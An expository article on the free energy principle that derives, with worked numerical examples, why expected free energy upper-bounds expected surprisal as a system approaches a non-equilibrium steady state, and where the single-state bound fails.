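# Expected free energy as an upper bound on surprisal in systems approaching a non-equilibrium steady state

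## What are surprisal, a steady state and a predictive density?

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how systems that stay distinct from their surroundings behave over time. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and he and others later extended it to cells and to self-organising systems in general. Its central quantity, variational free energy, is an upper bound on how improbable the current data are. Expected free energy is a related quantity for the future, which researchers mostly use to score possible courses of action.

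Expected free energy is also used to describe systems that are still settling down. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, argued that it is an upper bound on the surprisal, or improbability, of a system's future states as the system approaches a steady state. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, restated the result more generally and interpreted self-organisation as approximately minimising expected free energy. The argument compares two probability densities, one for where the system will be at some future time and one for where it ends up in the long run. Both come from standard statistical physics.

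### A noisy system and its density

Let x be a list of numbers that describes a system together with its environment: positions, concentrations, voltages. Suppose x moves according to

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Physicists call this a Langevin equation. The flow f is the velocity x would have without noise. The noise ω is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance 2Γ, and it is uncorrelated over time. The past affects what happens next only through the present value of x. Millidge and colleagues point out that a system with memory can still fit this scheme if x includes a summary of the relevant past.

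Nobody can predict a single path of such a system. The density over possible positions, p(x,t), is another matter. Imagine a million copies of the system that start at the same point, each with its own noise. They form a cloud, and the shape of the cloud changes in a fully determined way, which the Fokker-Planck equation describes:

∂p/∂t = −∇·(f p) + Γ∇²p

The first term on the right moves the probability density p along with the flow f, and the second spreads it out. This form assumes that Γ is the same everywhere and in every direction. The right-hand side equals −∇·J, where J = f p − Γ∇p is the probability flux, the net rate at which probability flows past each point, so probability builds up in a region only when more flows in than out.

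In many systems, transport and spreading come into balance and the density settles into a form that stops changing, called the steady-state density, p*(x). A particle that diffuses freely in open space has no such density, because its distribution keeps spreading for ever. The free energy principle assumes that p* exists. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues list this among the principle's conditions in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). Whether real organisms meet the condition is a separate dispute.

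The one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −x + ω, with Γ = 1, has an exact solution. Here x drifts back towards zero while noise perturbs it. This is the simplest Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family of processes as its worked example. The steady-state density is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose x = 3 at time 0. The density at a later time t is also a bell curve, with mean 3e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t). After half a unit of time the mean is 1.82 and the variance 0.63. After three units they are 0.15 and 0.998, and the starting point has almost no effect. A predictive density is a density of this kind, for the state at a future time given information about the start.

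### Equilibrium and non-equilibrium

A density can stay constant while the system it describes keeps moving in a preferred direction. Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with cream in coffee. Left alone, the cream diffuses until its concentration is the same throughout the cup. The molecules keep moving, but any movement is as likely as its reverse, so a film of the process would look the same played backwards. Physicists call this condition detailed balance, and a steady state that has it is an equilibrium. If somebody steadily stirs the mixed coffee in one direction, the concentrations still do not change, but the liquid circulates, and a reversed film would show it circulating the other way. This is a non-equilibrium steady state (NESS), and it lasts only as long as the stirring continues.

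At equilibrium, the flux J is zero everywhere. In a NESS, J is not zero, but the flow into any region equals the flow out. For example, a token might move around three positions in a circle, stepping clockwise with probability 2/3 and anticlockwise with probability 1/3. In the long run it spends a third of its time at each position, but 2/9 of all steps go from the first position to the second and only 1/9 go from the second to the first, so probability circulates. If both directions were equally likely, the token would still spend a third of its time at each position, but probability would not circulate.

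Living things are more like the stirred cup than the still one, because they must take in energy to keep their composition fairly constant. Millidge and colleagues warn that "energy" is a metaphor here, since the mathematics applies to any equation of the Langevin form, whether or not it describes a physical system. Writers on the free energy principle also tend to say "equilibrium" when they mean a steady state of either kind, as the walkthrough does in its discussion of expected free energy.

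### Two parts of the flow

Once a steady state exists, the flow that maintains it takes a particular form:

f(x) = (Γ − Q) ∇ ln p*(x)

The gradient ∇ ln p* points towards more probable states, so the Γ part of the flow climbs towards the peaks of the density. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix always gives a vector at right angles to the original, so the Q part of the flow runs along contours of equal probability. *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* (2022) describes the two parts in the same way. Researchers call the Γ part dissipative and the Q part solenoidal, and usually call the whole formula the Helmholtz decomposition.

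Substitution confirms that this flow leaves p* unchanged. Multiplying f by p* gives (Γ − Q)∇p*, because p*∇ ln p* is just ∇p*. Subtracting the spreading term Γ∇p* leaves a flux of J = −Q∇p*. The divergence of this flux is a sum of second derivatives of p* weighted by the entries of Q. These terms cancel in pairs, because swapping the order of differentiation leaves the derivative the same but reverses the sign of its weight. So the climbing flow exactly offsets the spread due to noise, and the circulating flow has no effect on the density. In their main text, Millidge and colleagues say instead that the circulating flow counteracts the noise, but their appendix and Friston's account both give the cancellation shown here.

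For example, let p* be a round bell-shaped density over two variables, each with variance 1, and let Γ = 1. If the off-diagonal entries of Q are 2 and −2, the flow at the point (1, 0) is (−1, −2), one unit inwards and two units sideways. Setting Q to zero removes the sideways motion and turns the NESS into an equilibrium, but leaves p* unchanged. So p* alone does not determine which kind of steady state a system has.

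When Γ or Q varies from place to place, the formula needs extra terms, which most writing on the free energy principle leaves out by assuming that both are constant. The term "time-reversible" can also be confusing. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), use it for the climbing flow and the noise together, because statistically they look the same in both directions of time. In classical physics, however, dissipative motion is the standard example of something irreversible.

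### The system and its surroundings

So far x has covered everything at once. The free energy principle divides it into four groups of states.

| Symbol | Name | In a bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| e | external states | the fluid outside and whatever is in it |
| s | sensory states | the surface of the cell |
| a | active states | filaments and flagella that move the cell |
| i | internal states | the chemistry of the interior |
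| y = (s, a, i) | particular states | the whole bacterium |
| α = (a, i) | autonomous states | everything in the bacterium except its sensory surface |

The environment acts on the sensory states, which affect the internal states. The internal states drive the active states, which act back on the environment. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) describes a fuller version in which some extra links are possible, but external states never act directly on the autonomous states, hence the name "autonomous". "Particular" comes from "particle", Friston's word for any system with this structure.

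The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket if, at the steady state, they make the inside and the outside statistically independent:

p*(e, i | s, a) = p*(e | s, a) p*(i | s, a)

If you already knew the exact state of the bacterium's surface and flagella, you would learn nothing more about the surrounding fluid by examining the bacterium's interior. This is a condition on probabilities, and a physical wall does not guarantee it. Millidge and colleagues stress that the literature often conflates the two.

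The predictive density q_t(e, y) is the density over external and particular states at time t, given the particular states at time 0. The external states at time 0 are unknown, so Friston averages over them, using their density given the initial particular states. A forecast for the bacterium and the fluid together can therefore be well defined even when only the bacterium's initial state is known. If the whole system settles, q_t approaches p* as t grows.

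### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability. A state with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable states have higher surprisal. Suppose that a receptor on the bacterium's surface is bound to a nutrient molecule 80% of the time in the long run and free the other 20%. Being bound has a surprisal of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and being free has a surprisal of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats.

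Surprisal depends on the choice of density, and two densities matter for the bound. Steady-state surprisal, −ln p*(y), measures how unusual a state is in the long run. Predictive surprisal, −ln q_t(y), measures how unusual it is under the forecast for time t. If the forecast probability that the receptor is free is 0.5, being free has a predictive surprisal of only 0.69, although its steady-state surprisal is still 1.61. Similarly, a fish being on a beach has high steady-state surprisal, but almost no predictive surprisal for someone who just saw it land there.

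The flow equation can also be read as a descent on steady-state surprisal, −ln p*, because ∇ ln p* points towards lower surprisal. The flow circles somewhat on the way down, which Friston likens to walking down a winding mountain path. In this sense, the free energy principle describes settled systems as minimising surprisal.

A density's entropy is its surprisal averaged under that same density. The entropy of the receptor's steady state is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats. The even-odds forecast has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two states. A NESS can also have maximum entropy. The token on the circle keeps circulating, but its steady state is uniform and so has the highest entropy possible for three positions (ln 3 = 1.10 nats). Millidge and colleagues describe equilibrium as the state of maximum entropy and say that a NESS falls short of it, but this cannot be true in general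 of the entropy of p*.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one density q is from another density p:

KL(q ‖ p) = the average under q of ln q − ln p

With the even-odds forecast as q and the receptor's steady state as p, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats. Swapping q and p gives 0.19, whereas an ordinary distance would be the same in both directions. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities agree. To see that it is never negative, note that ln z is at most z − 1. The average under q of ln(p/q) is therefore at most the average under q of p/q − 1, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is the negative of the first average, so it is at least zero.

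The average steady-state surprisal under the forecast is 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.92, which equals the forecast's entropy, 0.69, plus the divergence, 0.22 (the last digit differs by rounding). More generally, when outcomes are drawn from one density, their average surprisal under any other density exceeds their average surprisal under the first by exactly the KL divergence.

For the one-dimensional process that started at x = 3, the KL divergence between the predictive density and the steady state is 1.70 nats after half a unit of time, 0.61 after one unit and 0.01 after three. KL divergence can also measure how far a steady state is from equilibrium. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues give the rate of entropy production in a system that moves in discrete steps as the divergence between its forward and backward transition probabilities. This rate is (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 nats per step, for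 the token on the circle and zero for a token with even odds.

When states are continuous, surprisal can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at about 4, so the surprisal there is about −1.4. The entropy of a very narrow density is also negative. Both surprisal and entropy depend on the units of x. The KL divergence is independent of those units and never negative, so a bound that relies on it holds for densities as well as probabilities.

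### Variational free energy

Surprisal is often hard to calculate. To find p(y), the probability of some data or of a system's current state, one has to add up p(e, y) over every possible configuration e of the hidden causes, and there may be far too many. Variational inference, a standard technique in statistics, replaces the sum with an optimisation. It takes a manageable density q(e) as a guess about the causes and computes

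F = the average under q(e) of ln q(e) − ln p(e, y)

By the rules of probability, p(e, y) = p(e | y) p(y). The factor p(y) does not involve e, so it comes out of the average:

F = KL(q(e) ‖ p(e | y)) − ln p(y)

The divergence cannot be negative, so variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, F ≥ −ln p(y). The gap is the divergence between the guess and the true posterior p(e | y), the density of the causes given the data.

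Suppose that 72% of the time nutrient is plentiful nearby and the receptor is bound, and 8% of the time nutrient is scarce and the receptor is bound. The total probability of being bound is then 0.8, as before, and its surprisal is 0.22 nats. Given a bound receptor, the probability that nutrient is plentiful is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. If the guess q is even odds, it is 0.51 nats away from this posterior, so F is 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73 nats. Changing the guess to 0.9 lowers F to 0.22 nats, which equals the surprisal and is the lowest value F can take for any q.

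Friston calls F "particular free energy" when q is defined as the true posterior, which makes free energy equal to surprisal. He concedes that this could look like sleight of hand, and this is fair, because the equality then holds for any joint density and carries no information about what the system is doing. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) likewise argues that the identity between optimised free energy and surprisal is not evidence that a system has an explicit model of its world, updates beliefs or minimises free energy in its physical dynamics.

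Expected free energy has the same form, but with densities for a future time instead of the present. There is more than one way to make this substitution. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) starts by averaging the variational free energy over future observations, which looks like the obvious approach, and then notes that the standard definition in the literature is a different expression.

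### From scoring policies to steady states

Expected free energy was first used in active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of the free energy principle, to choose between policies, or sequences of actions. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) assumed that agents minimise the expected free energy of future outcomes. They split the value of a policy into an extrinsic part, which reflects how well its outcomes match the agent's goals, and an epistemic part, which reflects how much the agent would learn. They expressed the goals as prior preferences, a density over the outcomes that the agent favours.

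Friston's 2019 monograph replaced the preferences with the steady-state density. On this reading, the states that a system "prefers" are the ones it occupies in the long run. The monograph presents as a corollary that, once the predictive density has converged to the steady state, expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future autonomous state. The monograph was long and exploratory, and a year later Friston and colleagues acknowledged that it had not been externally peer reviewed and contained at least one technical error.

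The 2021 walkthrough by Millidge and colleagues gives a broader version of the claim with a shorter proof. Their version averages over all the particular states, and it applies at every moment as the system approaches the steady state as well as once it gets there. The proof uses little more than the fact that the KL divergence between q_t(e, y) and p*(e, y) cannot be negative.

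## How is expected free energy defined, and why does it bound expected surprisal?

Variational free energy averages ln q(e) − ln p(e, y), where q(e) is the guess about the external states and p(e, y) is the generative model. Millidge and colleagues define expected free energy in the same form, but replace the guess with the predictive density and the generative model with the steady-state density. Because the particular states y now lie in the future and are still unknown, expected free energy also averages over the forecast for y.

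| Role | Variational free energy, F | Expected free energy, G |
|---|---|---|
| Density over external states | a guess, q(e) | the forecast for e at time t, given y at time t |
| Joint density | a generative model, p(e, y) | the steady-state density, p*(e, y) |
| Particular states y | known | unknown, so G averages over q_t(y) |

Write ⟨ ⟩ for an average under the predictive density q_t(e, y). The definition is then

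G = ⟨ln q_t(e | y) − ln p*(e, y)⟩

The distribution q_t is already conditioned on the particular states at time 0. q_t(e | y) is also conditioned on the particular states at time t, so it is the forecast for the environment given both the system's initial state and the state it has reached by time t.

The formula in the walkthrough has an unmatched bracket, and the subscript on its average conditions on the particular states at time t, which would hold y fixed. The proof that follows works only if the average is taken jointly over e and y, given the particular states at time 0, so that must be the intended reading. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), contains the same formula.

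According to the thesis, a variational free energy is not strictly a KL divergence, although writers often use the same notation for both. One of its densities covers only the hidden causes, while the other covers causes and data together. The same is true of G, because q_t(e | y) sums to 1 over e for each y, whereas p*(e, y) sums to 1 over all pairs (e, y). The rule that a KL divergence is never negative therefore does not apply directly to G, which can be negative when states are continuous. To get a bound, one first has to separate a true KL divergence from the rest of G.

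### An example with four outcomes

Suppose a cell has two states, feeding (y = 0) and dormant (y = 1), and the water around it has either plenty of nutrient (e = 0) or little (e = 1). In the long run, the cell feeds half the time, and its state matches the nutrient level (y = e) 80% of the time. An observer sees the cell feeding at time 0 and makes a forecast for a later time t.

| Water and cell | Steady state, p* | Forecast, q_t | Forecast for the water, given the cell | ln q_t(e given y) − ln p*(e, y) |
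|---|---|---|---|---|
| plentiful, feeding | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.778 | 0.665 |
| scarce, feeding | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.222 | 0.799 |
| plentiful, dormant | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.609 |
| scarce, dormant | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.223 |

The fourth column comes from dividing each forecast probability by the total for that state of the cell. Feeding has a total of 0.9, for example, so the first entry is 0.7/0.9. To find G, weight the last column by the forecast probabilities:

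G = 0.7 × 0.665 + 0.2 × 0.799 + 0.05 × 1.609 + 0.05 × 0.223 = 0.717 nats

### The bound on predictive surprisal

By the rules of probability, q_t(e | y) is q_t(e, y) divided by q_t(y). Its logarithm is therefore ln q_t(e, y) − ln q_t(y), and the definition becomes

G = ⟨ln q_t(e, y) − ln q_t(y) − ln p*(e, y)⟩

Moving the middle term into an average of its own gives

G = ⟨ln q_t(e, y) − ln p*(e, y)⟩ + ⟨−ln q_t(y)⟩

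The first average is the KL divergence between the two joint densities. The other is the average predictive surprisal of the system's future state, which is the entropy of q_t(y). So

G = KL(q_t(e, y) ‖ p*(e, y)) + entropy of q_t(y)

Since the divergence cannot be negative, G is never smaller than the expected predictive surprisal. Millidge and colleagues take the same steps in the opposite order.

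For the cell, the entropy of the forecast is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The divergence, summed over the four outcomes, is 0.392 nats, and their sum is 0.717 nats.

Equality holds exactly when the divergence is zero, meaning that q_t(e, y) and p*(e, y) are the same density. This requires the environment and its statistical relation to the system to have reached steady state, as well as the system's own states.

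Friston also describes his version of the result as a lower bound on probability, which is equivalent because surprisal is negative log probability. For the cell, the forecast gives the state the cell turns out to be in a geometric average probability of e^(−0.325) = 0.72, and the bound implies that this average is at least e^(−0.717) = 0.49.

Friston compares the divergence in this identity to thermodynamic free energy, which also depends on how far an evolving density is from its steady state. However, thermodynamics applies it to a whole population of systems, whereas q_t is a forecast for one system. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) proposed a divergence of the same form as an objective for planning agents, with the agent's preferences in place of the steady state. They called it the free energy of the expected future. It equals G minus the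 entropy of q_t(y).

### The bound on steady-state surprisal

G can also be split by factoring the steady-state density and leaving the forecast alone. Since p*(e, y) = p*(e | y) p*(y),

G = ⟨ln q_t(e | y) − ln p*(e | y) − ln p*(y)⟩

The last term does not involve e, so it separates from the others:

G = ⟨−ln p*(y)⟩ + ⟨ln q_t(e | y) − ln p*(e | y)⟩

The first average is the expected steady-state surprisal. To read the second average, hold y fixed. Averaging over e then gives the KL divergence between two densities for the environment, one from the forecast and one from the steady state. Averaging that divergence over q_t(y) gives

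G = ⟨−ln p*(y)⟩ + average over q_t(y) of KL(q_t(e | y) ‖ p*(e | y))

Each divergence in the average is at least zero, so G is also an upper bound on the expected steady-state surprisal. Friston gives this identity as one of several ways to write expected free energy.

In the example, the cell feeds half the time in the long run, so both of its states have a steady-state surprisal of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and the expected surprisal is therefore also 0.693. When the cell is feeding, the forecast probability of plentiful nutrient is 0.778, close to the long-run figure of 0.8, so the divergence is only 0.0015. When the cell is dormant, the forecast gives even odds, although nutrient is usually scarce then, so the divergence is 0.223. The forecast probability of dormancy is only 0.1, so the average divergence is 0.024. Adding this to the expected surprisal gives 0.717 again.

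This bound is exact under a weaker condition than the bound on predictive surprisal. The two conditional densities must agree for every y with nonzero forecast probability, but q_t(y) can be anything. Suppose the forecast probability of feeding is still 0.9, but the water now has its usual relation to the cell. The four probabilities become 0.72, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.08, in the order of the table. G falls to 0.693 and equals the expected steady-state surprisal exactly, even though the joint density is still 0.368 nats from the steady state. Something close to this happens when an environment adjusts to a system much faster than the system changes.

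Millidge and colleagues had proved a similar inequality for agents that plan in their 2020 paper. They wanted a natural extension of variational free energy to the future that would still compare a posterior with a generative model and still bound surprisal. The functional they chose, the free energy of the future, has the same form as G, with preferences in place of the steady state. Their proof starts from the expected surprisal and applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

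They called the gap the posterior approximation error because in their setting it comes from imperfect inference, and an agent could shrink it with a better approximation. In a system still approaching steady state, the gap instead measures how much the environment's relation to the system differs from the one at steady state, and better computation would not reduce it.

### Which surprisal?

The two identities put three quantities in order:

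entropy of q_t(y) ≤ ⟨−ln p*(y)⟩ ≤ G

A KL divergence separates each pair, just as it separated the two averages for the bacterium's receptor.

| Lower quantity | Higher quantity | Gap | Value for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected predictive surprisal, 0.325 | expected steady-state surprisal, 0.693 | marginal divergence, between q_t(y) and p*(y) | 0.368 |
| expected steady-state surprisal, 0.693 | G, 0.717 | conditional divergence, between the two densities for e given y, averaged over q_t(y) | 0.024 |
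| expected predictive surprisal, 0.325 | G, 0.717 | joint divergence, between q_t(e, y) and p*(e, y) | 0.392 |

The marginal and conditional divergences always add up to the joint divergence. Friston writes this sum as an inequality and likens it to an integral fluctuation theorem, a type of result from the thermodynamics of small systems. In such theorems, the average of an exponential is 1, and an inequality for the exponent follows. Here, the exponential is p*/q_t, and its average is 1 provided that the forecast gives nonzero probability to everything that can happen in the steady state.

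For the cell, G is a tight bound on steady-state surprisal but a loose one on predictive surprisal, since G is more than double the predictive surprisal. It is not always clear which of the two a published account refers to. Millidge and colleagues first claim an upper bound on "surprisal" throughout self-organisation, with equality only at the steady state. They then prove the bound for predictive surprisal, for which the equality claim is correct. The equality claim is wrong for steady-state surprisal, and the cell with the usual relation to its water is a counterexample.

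Friston uses the same letter for predictive and steady-state surprisal, adding a time subscript for the predictive one. His corollary and its proof concern predictive surprisal, while the formulas that define expected free energy end with a bound on steady-state surprisal. Switching between them does little harm in his setting, because the two agree once the predictive density has converged, from what he calls the critical time onwards. They can differ a great deal during the approach to the steady state, which the walkthrough also covers. Friston also holds the future autonomous state fixed, which raises a separate problem.

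The idea that living things avoid surprising states concerns steady-state surprisal. Expected predictive surprisal measures only how uncertain the forecast is, and it is low even for the fish on the beach. The proof in the walkthrough covers only predictive surprisal, but the identity with p*(y) extends the conclusion to steady-state surprisal.

Either bound can be arbitrarily loose. Friston and colleagues note the same of variational free energy, where the divergence between the guess and the true posterior can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that in the long run a dormant cell has plentiful nutrient around it only 0.1% of the time, instead of 20%. If the forecast stays the same, the conditional divergence rises from 0.024 to 0.28 nats. If dormancy and plentiful nutrient never occur together in the steady state, but the forecast still gives that combination a probability of 0.05, G is infinite,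 so the inequality holds but doesn't limit the size of either surprisal.

### Risk and ambiguity

In variational free energy, Millidge and colleagues separate inaccuracy from complexity. Inaccuracy is the average of −ln p(y | e), and it is high when the guessed causes make the data improbable. Complexity is the divergence between the guess q(e) and the prior p(e), the density over causes before any data arrive. The same step works for G. Writing p*(e, y) as p*(y | e) p*(e) gives

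G = ⟨−ln p*(y | e)⟩ + ⟨ln q_t(e | y) − ln p*(e)⟩

The first term is called ambiguity and the second risk. Friston describes them as expected inaccuracy and expected complexity.

Ambiguity is high when the environment is heading for conditions in which the system's own state is hard to predict under the steady-state density. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, a 2022 account of the theory, describes ambiguity as conditional uncertainty about sensory states given external states. In G, however, the term covers all the particular states, not just the sensory ones, and it combines two densities, taking the outcomes from the forecast and their surprisal from the steady state.

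In the cell example, the cell's state suits the water with probability 0.75 under the forecast, so ambiguity is 0.75 × 0.223 + 0.25 × 1.609 = 0.570 nats. Only 0.309 nats of this is the forecast's own uncertainty about the cell once the water is known. The other 0.261 nats is a divergence between the forecast relation of cell to water and the long-run one, and it is zero only when the two relations agree.

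Risk measures how far the forecast for the environment, given the system's state, diverges from the environment's long-run density p*(e). In the long run, nutrient is plentiful half the time. If the cell is dormant, the forecast also gives even odds, so the divergence is zero. If the cell is feeding, the divergence is 0.163 nats. Risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.163 = 0.147 nats, and adding the ambiguity of 0.570 nats again gives G.

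Millidge and colleagues explain low risk as avoiding large divergences between the current density and the steady state, but this fits only part of the term. Risk is the sum of two quantities:

risk = KL(q_t(e) ‖ p*(e)) + mutual information between e and y under q_t

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For the cell, the divergence is 0.131 nats and the mutual information is 0.016 nats. As the system settles, the divergence falls to zero, but the mutual information may remain above zero.

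At the steady state, q_t equals p*, so the joint divergence in the first identity is zero and G equals the entropy of p*(y). For the cell, this is 0.693 nats. Ambiguity is 0.500 nats, the true uncertainty about the cell given the water, and risk is 0.193 nats, which equals the mutual information. Friston derives the general result that average expected free energy at the steady state equals ambiguity plus mutual information, which sum to the entropy of the particular states.

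| Nats | Forecast for the cell | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.570 | 0.500 |
| Risk | 0.147 | 0.193 |
| G | 0.717 | 0.693 |

Risk is higher at the steady state than in the forecast, because the cell's state is by then more informative about the water. The term therefore does not refer to a danger that a system escapes by settling.

The value of G at the steady state also depends on how varied the system's usual states are. A cell that fed 99% of the time in the long run would settle at a G of only 0.056 nats, while the cell in the example never gets below 0.693. The test of whether a system has settled is therefore whether G equals the entropy of q_t(y), regardless of how high or low G is. The bound holds at each moment separately, so it doesn't determine whether G rises or falls from one moment to the next.

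### What the inequality needs

Both derivations use only the product rule of probability and the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. They don't use a Markov blanket, a Langevin equation or the fact that q_t turns into p* over time, so the inequalities hold for any two joint densities. For example, G would still be at least as large as both kinds of expected surprisal if e recorded whether it was raining in Oslo and y whether a train in Osaka was late. Replacing the cell's steady state with equal odds for all four outcomes gives a G of 0.840 nats, which is above the surprisals of 0.693 and 0.325 nats (in the same order as before), although this cell never settles into such a state.

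The joint divergence measures how far the system still is from steady state only if p* is the density the system actually approaches, as the free energy principle assumes. In that case, the bound becomes exact once the system has settled.

At the steady state, a Markov blanket makes e and i independent given s and a, so p*(e | y) simplifies to p*(e | s, a), the form Friston uses in the conditional divergence. The forecast need not have this independence. While a bacterium is still settling, its interior may hold information about the surrounding fluid that its surface and flagella do not. The conditional divergence then includes that information, measured as the mutual information between e and i given s and a. It can therefore be above zero even if the surface and flagella, taken alone, already have their steady-state relation to the fluid.

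The bound also has a different use from the one in variational inference, where adjusting the guess q(e) brings F closer to a surprisal that is hard to calculate. In G, the dynamics determine q_t(e | y), so it cannot be adjusted. G is also usually no easier to calculate than the quantity it bounds, because evaluating q_t(e | y) generally requires both q_t(e, y) and q_t(y), and the entropy can be computed directly from q_t(y). The bound is therefore more useful for interpreting a system's behaviour than for calculating its surprisal.

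Later work uses "expected free energy" for a different quantity. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* states that "expected free energy is not a bound", and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this. In both, expected free energy is the action of a path, which measures how improbable a whole trajectory of autonomous states is. Its form assumes that the particular states are subject to very little noise. This does not contradict the bound on G, because G involves densities over states at a single time rather than a density over paths.

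The functional that planning agents use has q_t(e) where G has q_t(e | y). Millidge and colleagues showed in 2020 that this difference makes the functional a lower bound on expected surprisal whenever the agent's inference is accurate.

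## Does the bound hold for a single future state, or only on average?

The bounds so far average over all the states the system might be in at time t. Friston's original corollary concerns a single future autonomous state α (one configuration of the active and internal states), once the forecast has converged to the steady state. His proof first shows that expected free energy equals surprisal for each particular state y, then averages over the sensory states to get a bound for α alone.

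To define G for a single state, hold y fixed and average only over the environment:

G(y) = average under q_t(e | y) of ln q_t(e | y) − ln p*(e, y)

Averaging G(y) over the forecast for y gives back G. Factoring p*(e, y) as before gives

G(y) = −ln p*(y) + KL(q_t(e | y) ‖ p*(e | y))

G(y) is a variational free energy with the forecast as the approximate posterior, so it is at least the steady-state surprisal of y. This holds for every state y and at all times, even before the system reaches steady state.

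Predictive surprisal behaves differently. The amount by which G(y) exceeds it is

G(y) − (−ln q_t(y)) = KL(q_t(e | y) ‖ p*(e | y)) + ln(q_t(y)/p*(y))

The last term is negative whenever the forecast makes y less likely than it is in the long run. If that term outweighs the divergence, G(y) is smaller than the predictive surprisal and the bound fails. This happens for the cell that an observer saw feeding at time 0:

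| State of the cell | Forecast probability | G(y) | Steady-state surprisal | Predictive surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feeding | 0.9 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| dormant | 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

G(y) exceeds the steady-state surprisal in both rows. It exceeds the predictive surprisal by 0.589 nats if the cell is feeding, but falls below it by 1.386 nats if the cell is dormant. The forecast-weighted average of these two differences is 0.392 nats. This average equals the joint divergence, which is never negative, so the average bound always holds.

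The shortfall can be much larger. Take a system with no external states, so that G(y) is simply the steady-state surprisal. Let the steady state be a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 0.1. The one-dimensional process described earlier produces this forecast about 0.05 units of time after starting at x = 3.16. At y = 0, G is 0.92 nats and the predictive surprisal is about 44.8 nats, because a state typical of the system in the long run is almost impossible to reach so soon after that start.

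### Failures and the fluctuation theorem

In this example, the bound on predictive surprisal holds only for y between about 2.16 and 4.50. Under the forecast, y has a 0.4% probability of falling outside that range, so the bound rarely fails, though it can fail by an enormous amount.

The definitions imply a general limit on how probable such failures are under the forecast. If the bound fails by c nats or more at some state, the steady-state density there is at least e^c times the forecast density. All such states together have a steady-state probability of at most 1, so their forecast probability is at most e^(−c). For the dormant cell, c is ln 4, so the limit is 25%, and the forecast probability is 10%.

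Physicists draw the same kind of conclusion from integral fluctuation theorems, in which the average of e^(−Ω) is 1 for some quantity Ω, such as the entropy a process produces. Friston notes that Ω must be negative for some trajectories, even though its average cannot be. These trajectories, which physicists sometimes describe as violating the second law of thermodynamics, are exponentially improbable in large systems.

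For expected free energy, Ω is ln q_t(e, y) − ln p*(e, y). For the cell, it is 0.560 if the cell is feeding in plentiful nutrient and 0.693 if it is feeding in scarce nutrient. For a dormant cell, the figures are −0.693 and −2.079. Friston writes the inequality as

⟨ln q_t(e | y) − ln p*(e | y) − Δ⟩ ≥ 0

where Δ is the predictive surprisal of y minus its steady-state surprisal. This is the joint divergence again, and it does not rule out negative values for single outcomes.

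The resemblance to thermodynamics is mostly in form. The fluctuation theorems that Friston reviews compare the probability of a path with the probability of the same path in reverse, and the logarithm of this ratio measures the heat the system gives off. The inequality for expected free energy doesn't involve paths. The average of e^(−Ω) is 1 simply because the probabilities in p* sum to 1.

### When has a forecast converged?

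Friston avoids the failures by assuming that the forecast has already converged. He measures convergence with information length, which is how far a density has moved through the space of possible densities. Over a very short time step, this distance is the square root of twice the KL divergence between the density at the end of the step and the density at the start. The information length is the sum of these distances over all the steps.

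For a bell curve of variance 1 that moves from a mean of 3 to a mean of 0 without changing shape, the length is 3, one unit for each standard deviation. Friston's formula for linear systems gives the same figure. But if an observer knows the exact starting point of a continuous system, the length from time 0 is infinite, because the forecast begins infinitely narrow. The length measured from any later time onward can be finite, and is the more useful measure of convergence.

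As the forecast settles, the length stops growing. Friston compares this to imagining your own future. What you will be doing in an hour probably differs from what you are doing now, but your prediction for ten years from now would hardly differ from your prediction for an hour after that. After what he calls the critical time, the forecast effectively no longer depends on the initial state.

He illustrated this with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions can be chaotic. He ran 8,192 copies with the same initial particular states and tracked their density. When the motion was chaotic and the noise was weak, the density took about eight seconds of simulated time to converge. It took less than a second with much stronger noise, and the density also converged quickly when he changed a parameter so that the system settled near a single point.

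*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) stresses that "steady state" describes how the density evolves. The cell therefore keeps switching between feeding and dormancy after convergence, and the only thing lost is the information its initial state gave about its current one.

In many systems the critical time also depends on the chosen tolerance, because the forecast approaches the steady state without ever reaching it. For the one-dimensional process that starts at x = 3, the divergence falls to 0.01 nats after about three units of time. If it starts at x = 0, this takes only about 0.8 units, so the critical time depends on the starting state as well as the system.

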